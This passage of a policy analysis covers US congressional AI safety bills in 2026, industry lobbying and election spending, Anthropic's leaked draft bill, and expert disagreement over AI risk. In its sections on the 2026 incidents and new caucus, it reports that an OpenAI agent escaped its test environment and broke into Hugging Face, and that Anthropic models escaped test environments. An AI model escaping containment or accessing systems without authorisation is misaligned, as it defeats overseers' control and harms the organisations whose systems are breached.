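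Three cases can only suggest this pattern. Chile and the American states could act alone, whereas the roboticists needed rival countries to agree, which would be hard even if armies cared less about these weapons. The biologists have also had only two years to influence regulation. Mirror bacteria may provide a better test. If opposition matters most, governments should find a ban fairly easy to pass now, and harder once companies depend on techniques that could also be used to make a mirror cell.

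## Incidents, resignations and the US Congress in 2026

AI safety researchers had warned for years about losing control of an AI system before anyone could point to a serious case. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone. By early December members of Congress had drafted the strictest federal AI bills so far, but Congress had passed none. Many of the ideas in those bills were older than the break-in and the resignation, which brought them a much larger audience.

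### Bills that came before the alarm

Congress was already arguing about AI safety when the agent escaped. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the debate changed sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

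In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

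On 23 July Trahan and Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. This took only seven weeks, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In a statement from Obernolte's office, one cosponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill.

The Hugging Face breach had a more visible effect on a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, which would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch" that lets a person shut a system down. Lieu's office cited the breach as a reason for the bill. It also said the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an awkward substitute for a law about dangerous models.

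Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, "responds directly" to a statement by AI company employees, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The bill would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing institute, to track how far AI systems can research and build their successors.

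House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had given up his shares in the company to say so. Several Anthropic employees agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote that they really did believe AI could kill all humans, and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years.

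Coxon was describing what AI developers believed, and many of them had said something similar in the extinction statement of 2023. Yet within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

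One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon's warning was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee because it could learn about AI on other members' behalf, which is the kind of demand for expertise Löblová describes.

On 15 September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025 to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They wrote in a letter that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

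The next day Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups sent the Senate a letter with three minimum demands. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine advanced models, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The letter cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers.

### Stalled talks and a voluntary accord

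The best prospect for a law in 2026 was a Senate bill under negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted to make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and to let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

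The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of congressional action before the elections had essentially gone by 16 September.

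Some senators tried to pass bills without a full debate. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked the bill, The Express Tribune reported on 17 September in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). At the end of the month, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority. By then, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and both said no committee would act before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

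The White House offered a substitute for legislation. At the end of September, AI executives convened by Trump signed the accord, which relied mainly on self-regulation. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force later gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

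The presidential task force's deadline was a striking step for an administration that opposed regulation, and it matched one of the safety groups' demands more closely than anything Congress had done. But the deadline is easier to abandon than a law, and the task force can decide how strictly to apply it.

### New bills after the election

Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the most visible new efforts included Republicans. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), they cited the breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's later disclosure that its own models had also escaped test environments. The caucus can promote bills but cannot pass them,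 and it plans to bring in outside experts to brief members who do not sit on the relevant committees.

On the same day, Beyer, the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would combine penalties for companies with emergency powers for the government, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a draft text on 2 December, and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases on Targeted News Service. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues describe the bills' other main terms.

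| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | A government licence | Compliance with government safety standards |
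| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost immediately |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them |

Suppose a company finishes training a model and wants to use it internally before selling it. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test the model before the company's own staff could use it. MONITOR would require the company to get a licence before releasing the model to customers. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER would not require prior approval, so the government would have to step in if the model looked too dangerous.

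Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies, or limit the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would give CAISI powers that no American AI regulator has had.

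However, most of these powers would not take effect for 18 months, which is a serious weakness in a bill meant to control rapid progress. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on development could not begin until July 2028.

As announced in September, the proposal from Sanders and Casar would go further than any of these bills. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator decide when development was moving too fast, whereas Sanders and Casar want Congress to order a pause and ban superintelligence. A ban would leave less to officials' judgement, but it would need a definition of superintelligence that companies could not easily avoid. Defining it would raise the same problems as defining dangerous models in state law, with much more at stake.

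### What had become law

By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. Congress had not required AI developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to audits or delay dangerous models. The binding American rules on advanced models were laws in a few states.

Congress had already legislated on other uses of AI. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That December, Congress also passed a defence act with provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither law deals with a company losing control of its own model.

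The proposals had nevertheless changed considerably since June. The June draft would have overridden many state laws. The Senate draft of mid-September would have done the same, but it added a power to block models. By December, the three main House and Senate bills let the government block dangerous models and left stricter state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the change on state laws a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

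The change may also have made agreement harder. The Senate draft would have given companies a single national rulebook in exchange for stronger federal oversight, a trade the December bills don't offer. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### How many lawmakers are worried?

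In the forum post *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* of 19 November, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) Amram asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to grade every member's statements, then checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few. The House grades had less human checking.

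The totals include everyone with an A or a B on Amram's scale, so they combine quite different positions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who has said that advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today", gets an A, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, gets a B. The totals also depend on how much members talk about AI in public, so they would leave out a senator who worries about it privately but might include one who posted a single alarmed comment in September.

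Amram's tracker builds on an earlier count, Zephaniah Roe's January 2026 forum post *What Washington Says About AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.) Roe's post appeared before the announcement of Mythos, the breach and the resignation, so it could serve as a baseline. But a change in the totals would show a change in opinion only if both counts had graded the same kinds of statement in the same way. The membership of Congress has also changed. To measure the effect of Coxon's resignation, researchers would need to grade the same members' statements from just before and just after 8 September, preferably without telling the graders which were which.

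Even if the totals are right, they are well short of the votes needed to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill supported by all 42 senators would still be 18 votes short. The 120 House members are just over half of the 218 needed for a majority. Many of them might also reject any particular bill, since legislators who are concerned about catastrophe can still disagree about whether to prefer audits, licences or a ban.

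### Did experts supply the solutions?

In a common account of such episodes, based on Kingdon's work, experts develop solutions in advance and events create the opportunity to adopt them. The first part of this account can be tested by checking whether AI safety researchers had proposed the contents of the 2026 bills before July of that year.

| Provision in 2026 | Earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and outside checks | METR's proposal for company policies, September 2023 |
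| A licence before release (MONITOR) | Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 |
| Power to stop a dangerous release, and a shutdown capability | California's SB 1047, sponsored partly by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 2024 |
| Limits on AI that improves itself (SAFE AI) | The Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, March 2024 |
| A pause on advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | The Future of Life Institute's open letter, March 2023 |
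| A ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | The Future of Life Institute's public statement, October 2025 |

It is less clear where the idea of putting government evaluators inside companies came from. On 13 September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions, so the idea was at least circulating soon after Coxon resigned. Schiff also wrote of hearing for years from companies and workers in California about an existential threat from AI. This looks like the slow spread of ideas that Weiss called enlightenment, with the incidents making an old warning seem more urgent.

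Proposing a policy first does not prove influence. Governments already license medicines and aircraft, so a legislator could have taken the idea of licensing from there. Limits on automated AI research are better evidence, because few legislators would have thought of them unless someone had explained how AI might take over its own development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is stronger evidence still, because its supporters identify the statement it responds to. But that statement came from employees and executives of AI companies, some of whom would be subject to the resulting rules.

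The experts' definition of the problem has also reached Congress, with some changes. The July text of the bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage. But according to the accompanying summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. A company would therefore have to report an escape like the one in July, which California's law might not require.

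### Did the events open the window?

The bills are poor evidence that the breach or the resignation influenced Congress. Trahan and Obernolte published their draft the month before the breach, and Hawley and Blumenthal had written theirs the year before. The incidents could explain why Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote in September.

Lawmakers' stated reasons are only slightly more informative, because politicians choose reasons they expect to persuade others. The new caucus cited incidents, while Beyer cited both incidents and a "growing chorus" of expert warnings. A hacked company is easier to explain to voters than a theory about an AI system's goals, and the caucus's briefing paper focuses on automated hacking and threats to infrastructure, personal data and banks. Still, without the safety researchers, Congress might have treated the breach as an ordinary cybersecurity failure.

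The timing suggests that Coxon did more than the breach to draw public attention. The breach led to some legislation over the summer, but the rush of calls for action came only after Coxon's post, about two months later. The August recess could explain part of this delay. The breach may also have made the later warning easier to believe, much as the Antarctic ozone hole revived an argument that chemists had already made. The order of events alone is not enough to separate the breach's effect from Coxon's.

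Coxon's resignation is also hard to classify because it was both an expert's warning and a news event. It did not directly harm anyone, so it is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it got more attention from Congress than a real escape had. Experts can evidently create some of their own opportunities, but this may not work repeatedly, because a second resignation would be less surprising and predictions with specific dates can turn out wrong.

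The events probably made existing proposals more urgent and some stronger ones respectable. Without the events, Congress would probably still have had the FRONTIER Act and other AI safety bills by the end of 2026, since work on them had already begun. A bill with Republican support that allowed a regulator to slow AI development would have been less likely. The election, the safety groups' letter and the earlier resistance to overriding state laws may also have contributed to the stronger bills.

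Politicians took up AI within days, but none of this led to a law in 2026 because Republican leaders and the president did not want to legislate. It is too early to call the effort a failure, since Congress did not respond to the Exxon Valdez spill until the year after it happened. Democrats will set the agenda from January 2027, but to pass a bill they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough support to override a veto.

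## Industry lobbying, rival experts and disagreement over AI risk

Strict AI laws also face opposition outside Congress. Some AI companies spend heavily on elections to prevent such laws, and one has offered legislators its own draft law. Many experts doubt that AI could escape human control, or think other harms matter more. Politicians can therefore choose whose advice to take, as Governor Newsom did in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that one group of experts had promoted and then asked another group what to do.

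### How companies influence AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules or regulators that govern it towards its own interests. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a case as capture only if industry influenced the policy and the policy harms the public interest. Under this definition, a company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has not captured them.

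In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, most of them American. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Route | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win an AI race |
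| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on universities | 10 | Funding laboratories that need the companies' computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside industry as out of date |

Influence through the media also came up in seven interviews. Most interviewees feared that companies would cause AI rules to be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied to AI. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though there was little such policy in early 2024.

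Some interviewees worried that company documents such as Anthropic's scaling policy were setting the agenda for regulation. The later laws in California and New York suggest they were right. But Anthropic developed its policy with help from METR, so the laws can count as evidence of industry or expert influence.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of corporate influence, from lobbying to hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Companies most often tried to shape public debate, or ignored or stretched existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

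The counts are uncertain because they depend heavily on how the articles were chosen and coded. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had assembled on the subject of capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also includes a company's disregard for copyright law, whether or not this affects any new rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their study is best used as a catalogue of tactics to look for.

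### Election spending in 2026

Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, which includes the cryptocurrency industry, the source of most of the spending.

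AI companies and their investors have funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. One group, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Another group, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

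The biggest fight between the super PAC Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The Intercept put the two sides' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores told The Intercept that the money had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

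In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. A super PAC's overall record is a poor measure of its power, because it can support candidates who would have won anyway. White shows this with Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency group, which won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

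AI money did not reliably win seats, but the results do not show that voters share the safety researchers' fears. Public First also lost its most expensive race, and most Republicans supported by either network lost in a year when Democrats did well. Much of the public anger was about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this anger helped shape key races. The spending could still influence Congress if members avoid strict bills for fear of millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but that threat is weaker after such a poor result.

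### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Critics often say that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products sound powerful and therefore valuable. The warnings may also draw attention away from harm the products already do, and they can justify licences that only large companies can afford.

Most companies have opposed strict bills, which is evidence against the idea that they spread these warnings to get protective regulation. Leading developers opposed SB 1047 and tried to weaken the European Code, and Leading the Future's donors paid to defeat a legislator who had written a safety law. Norbert Wiener also made such a warning in 1960, before the companies existed.

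But companies have different interests, as DuPont's break with other chemical producers showed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown imposed on everyone could benefit the leading company. Amodei's concern may still be genuine, so Anthropic's requests to legislators are more useful evidence.

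### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have the government rely on outside evaluators, whom AI companies could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

If an evaluator found that a model was about to help somebody release a biological weapon, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could not order the company to withdraw the model. It would have to present its own detailed case to a federal court and persuade the court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The court would give no special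 weight to the department's view or the evaluator's, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the company, its users and the public.

Anthropic's bill takes its numbers from California's law, where they help determine which risks a company must plan for and report. The bill would instead use them to limit when the government could act, so a definition that began with safety researchers' warnings would protect a developer from being stopped.

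*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects criticisms of the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's law, noted that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Evaluators would need no licence, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would override the main state laws on advanced AI but would never let the Commerce Department set its own safety standards. Hashim found it better than the FRONTIER Act, however, on company security, escapes and automated AI research.

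Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, because the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two of the company's models. However, a law could protect companies from arbitrary orders by letting them appeal quickly after a shutdown. Requiring the government to win in court before a shutdown is poorly suited to a risk that is by definition imminent.

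### Experts who work for the companies

The bill also illustrates that, unusually, many AI safety researchers work for the companies they want governments to regulate. The scientists who studied the ozone layer worked mostly for universities and governments.

Staff at AI companies can study models that nobody outside has seen, and their warnings get attention, as Jacob Coxon's did. But their income may depend on the company's success, and their employer can restrict what they publish. Legislators may also mistake a company's lobbying position for the view of safety researchers in general. In October Yoshua Bengio advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, according to the newsletter Transformer.

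The community's quarrel with Anthropic became public on 18 November, the day before the company began selling shares. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record.

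The signatories agree about Anthropic but about little else. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, also signed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that founders of other AI companies signed as well, and they may have commercial reasons. The statement proposes no law. It is good evidence that prominent safety researchers no longer trust Anthropic to speak for them, but not of what they want instead.

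### Experts on present harms

Another community of experts studies the harm that AI already does, especially to people with little power. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Researchers in this field have since documented similar problems in hiring, policing and welfare.

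Some critics of AI attribute its harms to decisions by companies and governments about which data to use, where to install a system and whether anyone can challenge its results. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause on advanced AI. They argued that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds hid the responsibility of the people and companies who build and use these systems. They wanted companies to disclose what data they use and to be accountable for the results. Pausing development would not help someone already wrongly rejected for a job by an existing system.

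These researchers have also influenced the law. The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, and New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. But the city's law largely lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Experts on discrimination got their remedy into law, but the definition of which tools are covered removed much of its effect, a problem AI safety researchers have also faced.

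### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the safety researchers' view of AI's future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

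They therefore think people will have time to adapt and can remain in control through familiar methods, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown. They doubt that anybody would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. They also oppose confining advanced AI to a few companies, because they think such a restriction would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving software defences against AI-assisted hackers.

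The main disagreement is over whether an AI system could gain power without anybody granting it. Carlsmith argues that a capable enough system could take it. The escapes of 2026 give this some support, since nobody had authorised OpenAI's agent to enter Hugging Face's computers. But the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Nobody yet knows whether those methods would work on much more capable systems.

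### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that dramatic warnings about AI crowd out concern about present harms, at least among the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI that described a catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

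Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge that such headlines distract from present harms, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

Legislators and regulators, however, have limited time and money. An experiment with headlines cannot show whether a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction risk will skip a hearing on discrimination. Britain's decision to exclude bias from its renamed AI institute's work looks like the displacement critics fear, though it also reflected a political turn towards national security. Researchers would need to track committee agendas, budgets and staff time to test for distraction in government.

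### How much AI researchers disagree

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

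The survey answers are better evidence of widespread concern than of any particular probability. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It was 10% when the question covered only such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied.

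Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

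Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea in Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. It may, but people who find the argument unconvincing also have less reason to read about it, so the survey cannot show that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, know the arguments well and still reject them.

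Weak evidence prolongs the disagreement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a small pilot study, examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed the limits of their own findings, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded all ten papers, so the result is tentative. All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

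### Does a law need a consensus?

Cross expects cohesive expert communities to have more influence. Disagreement among experts helps a bill's opponents, because legislators who oppose it can nearly always find a distinguished computer scientist who agrees with them.

But experts can support the same rule while disagreeing about the probability of disaster. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The public answered almost identically. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. They still disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but all supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to be able to follow what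 AI companies were doing.

These points of agreement closely resemble the state laws. People worried about extinction can support incident reports as an early warning, and those who doubt the danger can support them as a way to find out whether it is real. The duty to stop lacks this broad appeal because a pause would cost companies a great deal, and those who consider AI a normal technology would see little benefit in it.

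Disagreement may therefore affect which remedy becomes law more than whether any law passes. Experts also disagreed about the Antarctic ozone hole in 1987, and governments adopted a moderate cut in CFCs that they could tighten later. AI safety researchers who want a duty to stop could similarly support a law that requires disclosure now and specifies which test results or incidents would trigger stricter rules. Sceptics could accept such a law more easily than an immediate pause, because the stricter rules would apply only if their predictions proved wrong.
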